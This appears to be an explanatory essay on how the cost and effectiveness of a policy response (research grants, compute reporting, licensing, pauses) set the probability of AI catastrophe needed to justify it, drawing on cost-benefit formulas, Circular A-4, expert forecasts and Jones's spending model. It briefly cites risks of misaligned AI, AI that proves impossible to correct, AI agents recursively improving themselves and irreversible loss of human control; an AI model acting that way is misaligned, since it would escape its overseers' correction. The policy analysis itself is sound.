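# How the cost of a response changes the probability of AI catastrophe needed to justify it

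## Why does the probability needed to justify a response depend on its cost?

Governments, companies and donors have to decide in advance what, if anything, to do about the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence may cause a catastrophe. In this debate, "catastrophe" usually means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. Proposed responses range from grants for safety research to a worldwide halt in development. A response is worth having only when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost. An expensive response therefore needs a larger risk to justify it than a cheap one does, though people often argue as if the same level of risk would justify either.

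Suppose a household on a flood plain hears that the river may rise overnight. Driving the car and the valuables to a relative's house uphill costs about $200 in petrol and lost wages. Leaving them costs $20,000 if the flood comes. Moving them for a hundred such warnings would cost $20,000, as much as the household would lose in one flood, so moving pays if more than one warning in a hundred comes true. If the only way to move them were a removal firm that charges $4,000, the household would need a 20% chance of flooding to justify it, even though the river and the valuables were the same.

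Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. In the model, someone facing a possible bad event, such as ice on a road, can either pay a fixed cost for protection or risk a larger loss. To minimize average expense, they should pay whenever the probability of the event is greater than the cost divided by the loss.

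### The formula

AI differs from the flood in that no available measure takes everyone out of danger. A research grant or a licensing law would remove some fraction of the risk and leave the rest, so the calculation needs four quantities. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, C the cost of the measure, and e its effectiveness, meaning the fraction of p that it removes. Without the measure the expected loss is p × L. With it, the probability falls to p × (1 − e), the expected loss falls to p × (1 − e) × L, and somebody pays C. The measure comes out ahead when

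p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the required probability, p*, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the measure pays for itself:

p* = C/(eL)

Because the numerator is just C, doubling the cost doubles the required probability, p*. If p* is greater than 1, even a certain catastrophe would not justify the measure. The formula assumes that C is lost whether or not the catastrophe happens. This is accurate enough for a grant, but very costly measures need a modified formula, because a catastrophe would also destroy many of the benefits that such measures give up.

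Expressing L in dollars requires a monetary value for lives. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US policy uses a figure of about that size. Multiplying $10 million by eight billion people gives a loss from human extinction of $80 quadrillion. This counts only people now alive, and the loss is larger if future generations also count, which is contested.

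The total equals roughly seven hundred years of world output, so nobody could pay it, and it applies a figure drawn from tiny individual risks in a rich country to the certain death of everyone. It can still serve as an example. Suppose a measure removes 1% of the risk, so that e is 0.01. If the risk is 10%, the measure lowers it to 9.9%. Then e × L is $800 trillion. At a cost of $8 billion, p* is 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Raising the cost a hundredfold, to $800 billion, raises p* to 0.1%. Another hundredfold increase, to $80 trillion, a large part of one year's world output, raises p* to 10%.

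Comparing p with p* makes sense only if both refer to the same event, and AI forecasts often blur different events together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI from "existential endpoints" such as permanent human disempowerment, which can also happen without such a catastrophe, for instance through a gradual loss of power. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% probability and one in ten such catastrophes would lead to an endpoint. The total existential risk is then 1% plus the risk of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe. Someone who compared the 10% with a p* calculated for extinction could be using a probability several times too high.

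### Break-even analysis

Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) notes that quantitative cost-benefit analysis has been central to US rulemaking for forty years, although economists admit that they cannot yet quantify some important benefits. Break-even analysis is one way to deal with this problem. The analyst calculates the value of the unknown quantity at which benefits would equal costs, then judges whether the true value is plausibly higher. For example, a rule that costs $100 million and brings $70 million in measurable benefits breaks even if its unquantified benefits are worth $30 million. When the unknown quantity is the probability of a catastrophe, its break-even value is p*.

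In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guides federal agencies on this kind of analysis through Circular A-4. The circular recommends break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis, when important effects are hard to measure. The version in force dates from 2003. OMB published a revision in November 2023, but the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the earlier text. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates the rescission to February 2025, and Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still treated the 2003 version as current.

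The choice of version matters a good deal for a risk like this one because the two versions use different discount rates, which shrink future gains and losses relative to present ones. According to Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, the 2003 text has a default rate of 7% a year, and the draft proposed 1.7%. Discounted at 7%, a loss thirty years away counts for about 13% of its full size, compared with about 60% at 1.7%, so for a cost paid today the older rate makes p* more than four times higher. Cordes thought 1.7% was too low and preferred about 3%. Another reviewer, the economist W. Kip Viscusi, also asked for a higher rate.

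Counting only losses to Americans changes the result further. Under the 2003 version, analysts focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Counting about 340 million Americans instead of eight billion people lowers L to $3.4 quadrillion. If Americans bore the whole cost of the $800 billion measure in the example, its p* would rise from 0.1% to about 2.4%.

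US agencies also face a limit on new rules that applies however large the risk. The 2025 order requires them to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one. It also set a target for that fiscal year that the total cost of new rules, net of repeals, be "significantly less than zero". The order exempts national security regulations and allows waivers in emergencies.

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, a US federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, applied the same arithmetic to four kinds of disaster: asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. According to *The Big One*, a critical review of the book by Parson (2007), Posner held that one simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis could usefully assess all four, and that all four deserved more attention than they were getting.

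Posner often worked backwards from what a government was already spending to the probability that would justify it. In a talk reported by the American magazine Reason, he put the cost of a plague attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research against such an attack. Dividing that spending by the cost of the attack gives an annual probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the actual probability was much higher, which by this reasoning would mean the government was spending too little.

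That inference depends on the unstated assumption that $2 billion a year buys complete protection. If the research removed 1% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 1 in 5,000 a year, and Posner would have needed a much stronger claim about the threat to justify even the existing budget.

The cost and the probability must also cover the same period. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, cites the 2005 flooding of New Orleans, which the Army Corps of Engineers had given a 0.33% chance of happening in any year. That adds up to almost 10% over thirty years. The annual probability should be compared with a yearly maintenance budget, and the thirty-year probability with the price of a levee built to last that long. Published probabilities of AI catastrophe often cover several decades, in which case they should be compared with the total cost of a measure over those decades.

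### Four responses and three kinds of cost

The cheapest of the four responses examined here is funding safety research, which means paying for people and computing power to find out how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to detect when they do not. A compute reporting rule is the next cheapest. It requires telling a government about large training runs or computing clusters, but not getting its permission. Licensing costs more, and forbids anyone to train or release certain AI systems without prior official approval. The most expensive response is a pause or moratorium, which halts the development of more capable AI for a fixed term, until some condition is met, or indefinitely. This order holds for typical versions, but a huge research programme could easily cost more than a light reporting rule, and a licence that covered only a handful of systems might cost less than either.

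Money spent on researchers' salaries, licensing staff and companies' compliance work is the easiest cost to see. For the stricter measures, it is probably also the smallest. Forgone benefits, the gains in income, health or lives that a measure prevents or delays, can be much larger. For example, if a licensing office with a budget of $100 million imposes a three-month delay on AI products worth $400 billion a year to their users, the delay costs about $100 billion. That is a thousand times the office's budget, and none of it appears in the government's accounts.

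A measure can also create new risks. A licensing regime might concentrate control of AI in a few firms, and computing power might build up during a pause and cause a sudden burst of progress when the pause ends. If the new risk is of the same catastrophe, it lowers e. A measure that adds more of this risk than it removes has a negative e, so no probability of catastrophe can justify it. Other new harms, such as higher prices from weaker competition, belong in C. Analysts have to count each harm in either e or C, because counting it in both would make the measure look worse than it is.

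Much of the case against regulation rests on forgone benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which defends an international duty to regulate AI, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who finds an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks because doing so would obstruct progress that brings extraordinary benefits. Such critics add that a remote harm must be discounted by the unlikelihood that it will happen, which the formula does by multiplying L by p. The strength of the objection about forgone benefits depends on how much benefit a given measure would forgo. It is a serious argument against a moratorium but a very weak one against a research grant, which delays no product.

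In reply, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes cost-benefit analysis from cost-effectiveness, the choice of the least costly means to a given end. It interprets the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as asking only for cost-effectiveness where damage could be catastrophic. One advantage of cost-effectiveness is that it requires no estimate of p. It can be used to compare the costs of different ways to achieve a given cut in risk, but not to decide how large a cut is worth the cost, which is what most of the disagreement over licensing and pauses is about.

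### Why "high enough to act" has no single answer

Two people can agree that the risk is 1% and still disagree about policy without either making a mistake. In the example above, 1% is ten times the probability needed to justify the $800 billion measure, but a tenth of that needed to justify the $80 trillion one. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 5% should both back the $8 billion measure and reject the $80 trillion one, despite disagreeing about the risk. Opposition to a pause is therefore poor evidence that a person thinks the danger is negligible. Because a government can adopt a cheap measure first, the step up to a more expensive one has to be justified separately, and this usually takes a higher probability than justifying the expensive measure over doing nothing.

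*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how much the acceptable risk can vary within a single economic model. The model's decision-maker is a benevolent social planner, an imaginary authority that weighs everyone's welfare. The planner accepts transformative AI with a one-off risk of extinction at the moment AI takes over only if that risk is below 0.28%. The limit rises to 1.2% if the main danger instead arrives fifty years later, because the AI has proved impossible to correct. In a third calculation, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate a 1% risk. That figure compares risky AI with a world in which the good outcome is certain, so it is a price for complete protection, which no available research programme can promise.

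Physicists had a version of this argument over whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* accepts that no sensible conclusion about such a risk is possible without a cost-benefit analysis, since no risk is worth taking unless it brings some benefit. It also accepts that some forms of that analysis might show that a limit far below 1 in a quadrillion a year is too strict. But it argues that no cost-benefit argument can establish that a risk is negligible. The same is true of AI. If p is below p* for a moratorium, the moratorium costs too much for what it would achieve, but the danger may still be large.

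### Comparing values and sharing costs

The formula works only if deaths, lost income, delayed medicines and restrictions on what people may build or publish can all be measured in the same unit. That unit is usually dollars, though lives or years of healthy life would also work. Someone who thinks no amount of extra income can make up for a risk to everyone's survival will not accept dividing C by L, and more careful measurement won't settle that disagreement.

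The formula also doesn't account for who bears the cost. As Cordes points out, standard analysis gives a dollar the same weight whoever gains or loses it, so C measures a patient's five-year delay in treatment and a shareholder's smaller dividend in the same units. The required probability also depends on whose losses L includes. If a company worth $1 trillion counts only its own possible losses, its L is 80,000 times smaller than the $80 quadrillion in the example, so the probability needed to justify any safeguard it pays for itself is 80,000 times higher. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and it is a standard reason for regulation.

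The 2023 version of Circular A-4 gave more weight to gains and losses among poorer people, to account for how costs and benefits are distributed. Viscusi considered these weights the circular's most problematic part. Cordes preferred to present the unweighted totals first, with a separate account of who gains and who loses, and let elected politicians weigh the two.

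## How does a measure's effectiveness change the required probability?

For simplicity, the $8 billion, $800 billion and $80 trillion measures each removed 1% of the risk. If they removed only 0.5%, each would need twice the probability of catastrophe to be justified, because the required probability p* is C/(eL), where e is the measure's effectiveness. With a loss of 1,000 units, a measure that costs 10 needs a probability of 1% if it removes the whole risk, 2% if it removes half, and 10% if it removes a tenth. If it removes only 1% of the risk, it breaks even only when catastrophe is certain.

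Arguments about AI policy often leave out e. One person puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, and both argue as if a response would remove all of it. Researchers have encouraged this habit by collecting many estimates of p and few of e. A question in a 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, without mentioning any policy. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is also about p. It tries to explain why the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99% while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

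The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to narrow a disagreement about the probability of catastrophe. The institute brought together 22 people in two groups. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the other group's estimate of 0.12%. They looked for near-term forecasting questions whose answers would most change their beliefs about the risk. But two people who agreed on 20%, and put a measure's effectiveness at 50% and 0.3%, would disagree about the measure's value by the same factor.

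*The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of about 10–25% while continuing to build. A low e could also explain this apparent inconsistency, since they may think one company stopping would remove little of the risk.

### Limits on what a measure can achieve

A measure reduces the absolute risk by p × e, which cannot exceed p because e cannot exceed 100%. If the probability of catastrophe is 4% and the loss is 1,000, a perfect measure is worth 40, so no measure that costs 50 is worth having at that probability.

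When e is zero, the measure has a cost but no benefit, so no probability justifies it. When e is negative, the measure raises the probability of catastrophe by a fraction of p, so it does more harm when p is higher. People who think the catastrophe is most likely therefore have the most reason to oppose a measure they expect to backfire.

Published probabilities may also assume that some measures will work. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, a 10% risk from AI this century, already allows for large efforts to reduce the danger. If those efforts halve the risk, it would be 20% without them, and someone who used 10% to judge them would find only half their actual benefit. For a new measure added to the expected efforts, 10% is the right starting point.

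### How measures lose effect

A measure can greatly reduce one danger but reduce the total risk of catastrophe much less. If misuse by humans accounts for 30% of the total risk, a rule that halves the risk from misuse has an effectiveness of 15%. Rules also often rely on a proxy for danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using the amount of computing power in a training run to decide when to pause, and acknowledges that this is an indirect proxy for risk. Such a rule would miss a dangerous system built with less computing power, even if its developer wasn't trying to avoid the rule.

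Other measures are less effective because they start too late. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and sequences, which would make it harder to build a pathogen with help from AI. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that the world is not on track to do this well enough before high-risk AI models are widely available. If 40% of the risk comes before a measure takes effect, its effectiveness over the whole period cannot exceed 60%.

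Evasion also reduces a measure's effectiveness. A buyer can split a suspicious DNA order among several suppliers, so the same article recommends a central system to detect split orders. Activity can also move to places the rule does not cover. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automating policy analysis, includes a machine-drafted stress test of a rule that domestic computing providers must report large training runs. The draft's suggested fixes include identity checks on the providers' customers and reciprocal reporting between countries. If developers abroad have weaker safeguards than the domestic developers they replace, relocation could make e negative.

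A measure can also displace a more effective one. Suppose a legislature has time for only one AI bill, and it passes a reporting rule that removes 2% of the risk instead of a testing requirement that would have removed 5%. The reporting rule leaves the risk higher than it would otherwise have been, though lower than with no law.

A measure can reduce the risk in one way and increase it in another. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop on AI policies. Participants estimated a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030 without limits on computing power, and a 68% chance with them, because the limits would stop the leaders from pulling far ahead. More frontier developers could mean more intense competition. The group that examined this still expected the benefit of slower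 progress to outweigh the harm, so they thought e was positive but smaller than the slowdown alone would suggest.

### Do restrictions work less well as developers multiply?

A restriction can also weaken gradually as more people become able to build what it restricts. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, made this argument about all measures that change which AI systems exist or who can use them. They cited an estimate that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, according to another estimate they cited, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers will release models without safeguards, some countries will allow it, and small teams with access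 to a model's internal parameters can remove safeguards cheaply.

Suppose three developers each contribute a third of the risk, and a rule removes 60% of the risk from each, so it is 60% effective. If nine more developers appear outside the rule's reach, and all twelve contribute equally, its effectiveness falls to 15% and the required probability, p*, quadruples.

Bernardi and colleagues wanted governments to complement restrictions with adaptation, which means reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread. Their examples include spare capacity in critical infrastructure and better detection of intrusions into computer systems. They also accepted that restrictions on the most capable systems at any given time might remain feasible, since these would not apply to a growing number of small developers.

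The premise has found more support in later work than the remedy has. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* agrees that more efficient training would soon make any fixed computing threshold outdated, and suggests using tests of AI capabilities to adjust the threshold. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, are doubtful about leaving protection to businesses and users. They argue that where the AI system itself makes the harm possible, as with dangerous capabilities or misaligned goals, these groups would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms.

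A rule's effectiveness depends heavily on which systems could cause the catastrophe. If only the most advanced ones could, a rule that covers the few developers at the frontier stays mostly effective even as cheaper models spread. If a system several years old could also cause it, the same rule only delays the danger.

### Choosing between a cheap measure and a dearer one

Governments rarely choose between an expensive measure and nothing at all. Let measure 1 cost C1 and remove e1 of the risk, and let measure 2 cost C2 and remove e2, with both figures higher. The net benefit of each is the loss it prevents minus its cost. Measure 2 is the better choice when

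p × e2 × L − C2 > p × e1 × L − C1

Moving the costs to one side and the benefits to the other, then dividing, gives the incremental required probability:

p > (C2 − C1)/((e2 − e1)L)

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000. Measure 1 costs 1 and removes 20% of the risk, and measure 2 costs 50 and removes 40%. Compared with doing nothing, measure 1 is justified if the probability of catastrophe is at least 1/200, or 0.5%, and measure 2 is justified if it is at least 50/400, or 12.5%. But moving from measure 1 to measure 2 costs another 49 and removes another 20% of the risk, so the move is justified only if the probability is at least 49/200, or 24.5%.

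| Probability of catastrophe | Net benefit of measure 1 | Net benefit of measure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | −0.4 | −48.8 |
| 5% | 9 | −30 |
| 15% | 29 | 10 |
| 30% | 59 | 70 |

At 15%, measure 2's benefits exceed its costs, but it is still the wrong choice because measure 1 has almost three times the net benefit.

A good intermediate option further raises the probability needed to justify a stronger measure. Suppose a third measure costs 10 and removes 35% of the risk. Moving to it from measure 1 requires a probability of catastrophe of only 6%, but moving from there to measure 2 costs another 40, removes only another 5% of the risk, and requires a probability of 80%. Claims about weaker versions of a policy therefore matter. For example, a policy brief in *GPS-Bench* claims that phasing in a licence for training frontier models would keep most of the risk reduction of immediate licensing.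 An automated tool generated this claim, and no measurement supports it. If it were true, the extra cost of immediate licensing would have to be justified by the small part of the risk reduction that phasing in loses.

The calculation so far assumes that a government must choose between the measures. If it can use both, and they work independently, measure 1 leaves 80% of the risk and measure 2 removes 40% of that, for a combined effectiveness of 52%. Adding measure 2 now costs 50 and removes 32% of the original risk, so the probability of catastrophe must be at least 15.6% to justify adding it. The more the measures overlap, the higher the required probability.

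### Estimates of effectiveness

Few published studies quantify how much a specific AI policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Surveys usually ask experts whether a measure would help, not by how much, so all of them could agree on a measure that removes only 1% of the risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures and reported the share who agreed that each would reduce risk. The survey assumed that the measures were mandatory, well executed and competently overseen, which rules out much of the evasion and weak enforcement that lowers e in practice. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) asked 51 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AI companies should do.

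Saeri and colleagues came closer to measuring e. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. Over three rounds, the 272 participants estimated the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 from the kinds of AI risk they knew about. They considered two scenarios: business as usual, and one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Dividing the fall in probability between the two by the business-as-usual probability gives an implied effectiveness.

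| Source of risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

These figures don't describe the effect of any particular policy. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different packages. Their definition of catastrophe is also broad. It includes events that cause a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and measures that halve the risk of such an event might reduce the risk of extinction much less.

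The best evidence on specific measures comes from conditional forecasts, in which people estimate a probability with and without a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' internal parameters private and guarded against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

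By these figures, the package removes 68% of the total risk and 89% of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The 89% figure applies if p is the probability of an AI-caused epidemic, and the 68% figure applies if p covers every human-caused epidemic. The package combines restrictions on AI models with screening outside the AI industry, so these figures offer some support for combining restriction with adaptation, as Bernardi and colleagues had urged.

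Nobody can yet check those estimates of e, but some of the same group's other forecasts have been tested. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a separate exercise in which superforecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did. People who know a danger well may not be good at estimating what would reduce it.

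Participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop also considered software restrictions. They put the chance that AI agents would recursively improve themselves at 90% by default, 67% if a rule stopped language models from calling their own APIs, and 60% if the United States also banned the open release of powerful models. The first rule cuts the probability by about 26%, and both together cut it by about 33%. If the two rules cost the same, justifying the addition of the second would take a probability of catastrophe more than three times as high as justifying the first. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the systems they had in mind are now three years old.

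These answers also concern a step on the way to catastrophe, and making that step a quarter less likely does not necessarily reduce the risk of catastrophe by a quarter. In the institute's exercise on the laboratory trial, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in what AI helps people do in a laboratory with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead because a government may adopt a policy in response to growing danger, which makes the policy look less effective than it is. Participants in the 2023 workshop put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 10%, but at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. Worlds with limits would therefore be more likely than others to have already had such a catastrophe.

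The effectiveness of a policy to slow AI progress depends on how likely it is to succeed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. On these forecasts, a policy certain to turn rapid progress into slow progress would have an effectiveness of 80%, but no policy can guarantee that change. A policy with a one-in-ten chance of achieving it would have an effectiveness of 8%. How much a pause would reduce the risk is disputed.

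### Numbers from models and from other risks

Three formal models of AI policy, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), take their value for e from the same worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. In the example, AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 40% when independent assessors estimate the risk each company poses and the government caps it, which is an effectiveness of 47%. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes these figures as judgments used to illustrate a scenario, so their use in three papers is no more evidence for them than their use in one would be.

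The models do show that e can depend on p. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also considers a lower starting risk, and assumes that the regime reduces the cumulative hazard (the sum of the risks at each moment) by the same proportion, which works out at about 63%. The regime then lowers a 25% probability to 10%, an effectiveness of 60%, compared with 47% when the probability starts at 75%. At Yampolskiy's 99%, the regime's effectiveness would be only about 17.5%, because when catastrophe has many chances to happen, one that is avoided at first will often happen later.

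For some regulated risks, researchers can measure how well a rule works. People die on the roads every year, so researchers can compare deaths before and after a rule takes effect. Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom have fallen partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns. Nuclear war is closer to the AI case, and its numbers also come from forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths by 2045 at 5%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. Six policies together could halve the risk if governments fully implemented all of them.

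*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* gives estimates for one of the six measures, reviews of how nuclear-armed states guard against accidental launches. Experts expected the reviews to reduce the risk by 20%, and superforecasters by 10%. Given their different starting probabilities, that is an absolute reduction of 1 percentage point for the experts and 0.1 for the superforecasters. The two groups differ fivefold on p, but tenfold on the absolute reduction because they also disagree about e.

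### Is effectiveness too uncertain to use?

Even with evidence this thin, the calculation should include e. Comparing cost with p × L alone assumes that e is 100%, and none of the estimates above comes near that for total risk. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton face a similar lack of data about nuclear escalation, and argue in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) that forecasts can still help people understand and manage it.

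A rough range for e is often enough to decide whether a measure is justified. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest effectiveness that would justify a measure at a given probability, C/(pL). At a 1% risk of extinction and a loss of $80 quadrillion, the $8 billion measure needs to remove only 0.001% of the risk. A sceptic who puts its effectiveness at 1% and an enthusiast who puts it at 60% should both support it. The $80 trillion measure needs to remove 10%, so the same two people would disagree about it, and better evidence on e would be very useful.

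The objection is much stronger when e might be negative. Suppose a measure is equally likely to remove 20% of the risk or to add 10%. Its average effectiveness is 5%, so its required probability is four times what its supporters would calculate from the favourable case. If nobody knows which outcome is more likely, the average itself might be negative, and the formula can't show whether any probability would be high enough.

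Using averages can also overstate a measure's benefit if the measure works worst where the danger is greatest. Suppose AI is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 2% risk of catastrophe that the measure would halve, or very dangerous, with a 30% risk that it would cut by a twentieth. The measure would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point in the first case and 1.5 in the second, or 1.25 on average. Multiplying the average risk, 16%, by the average effectiveness, 27.5%, gives 4.4 points, about three and a half times the correct figure.

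## How much risk justifies paying for safety research?

Safety research doesn't stop anyone from building or selling anything, so its cost, C, is little more than salaries and computing power. Its effectiveness, e, is much harder to estimate. The level of risk needed to justify the research therefore depends mostly on a guess about how much each dollar spent on it reduces that risk.

### Current spending

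The AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017, according to a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate cited in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, last updated in January 2026, puts the total at $150–400 million a year and counts about 1,100 full-time researchers, 600 on technical work and 500 on governance. The wiki is largely machine-written and its range is wide, but firmer totals are hard to find, partly because someone has to guess how much of each organisation's work counts as safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* relies on such guesses, and one reader thought its headcount was probably much too low.

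Funding for safety research seems to be growing. FAR.AI, a research institute, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). In a company blog post, *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, Klein (2026) counted over $200 million in new funding announced in the first quarter of 2026, though such announcements can cover several years of work.

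At $400 million a year, ten years of research costs $4 billion. If the risk of extinction is 1% and the loss is $80 quadrillion, the research pays for itself if it removes 0.0005% of that risk. Few people who accept that the risk is 1% would object to the current budget because of its cost. They disagree much more about whether to spend ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much.

### Jones's estimate

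Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to respond to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so Jones suggests that spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

Like Posner's inference from plague research, this comparison leaves out e. The 4% didn't provide complete protection, since Covid still killed 1.3 million Americans. Jones also accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount.

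A second argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of income a year. But this figure, like the 10% of consumption in *The Economics of p(doom)*, is the value of removing the whole risk.

To include effectiveness, Jones built a model with a single period, ten years long in the baseline. A typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of the period there is one chance of extinction, and anyone who survives it enjoys the rest of their life. AI arrives whatever the person does, unlike in Jones's 2024 paper on whether to develop it at all. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar would bring as much benefit if they consumed it. Jones rearranges this condition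 as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. The effectiveness term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. It differs from e, which describes a whole programme. Jones's cautious guesses are 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V. The figure for V comes from dividing $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000. The product of the three is 1.8%.

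Instead of a guess about η, the full model uses a curve relating spending to risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and half of it would remain no matter how much was spent. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the rest, so the risk falls from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. Jones then calculates the best share of GDP to spend in each of the ten years.

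| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

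### The lowest risk at which any spending pays

In the baseline model, the first dollar spent on safety is worth more than the consumption it replaces when

6.93 × 0.5 × δ0 × 121 > 1

where δ0 is the risk before any spending. The 6.93 is ten times the natural logarithm of 2, and describes how quickly the removable risk starts to fall. The 0.5 is the share of the risk that spending can remove. The 121 is the value of the life a person has left after ten years, about $7.5 million, discounted at 1% a year and divided by $56,000. Solving for δ0 gives a required probability of 0.24% per decade.

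That answer is ten times too low because the formula mixes two units. The 6.93 is based on spending as a multiple of ten years' income, while the 121 is the value of life as a multiple of one year's income. The formula therefore includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. In matching units, the 121 becomes 12.1 and the required probability rises to 2.4% per decade. Jones's baseline risk is 1%, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

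A calculation in dollars confirms this. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $25,000 if a life is valued at $7.5 million.

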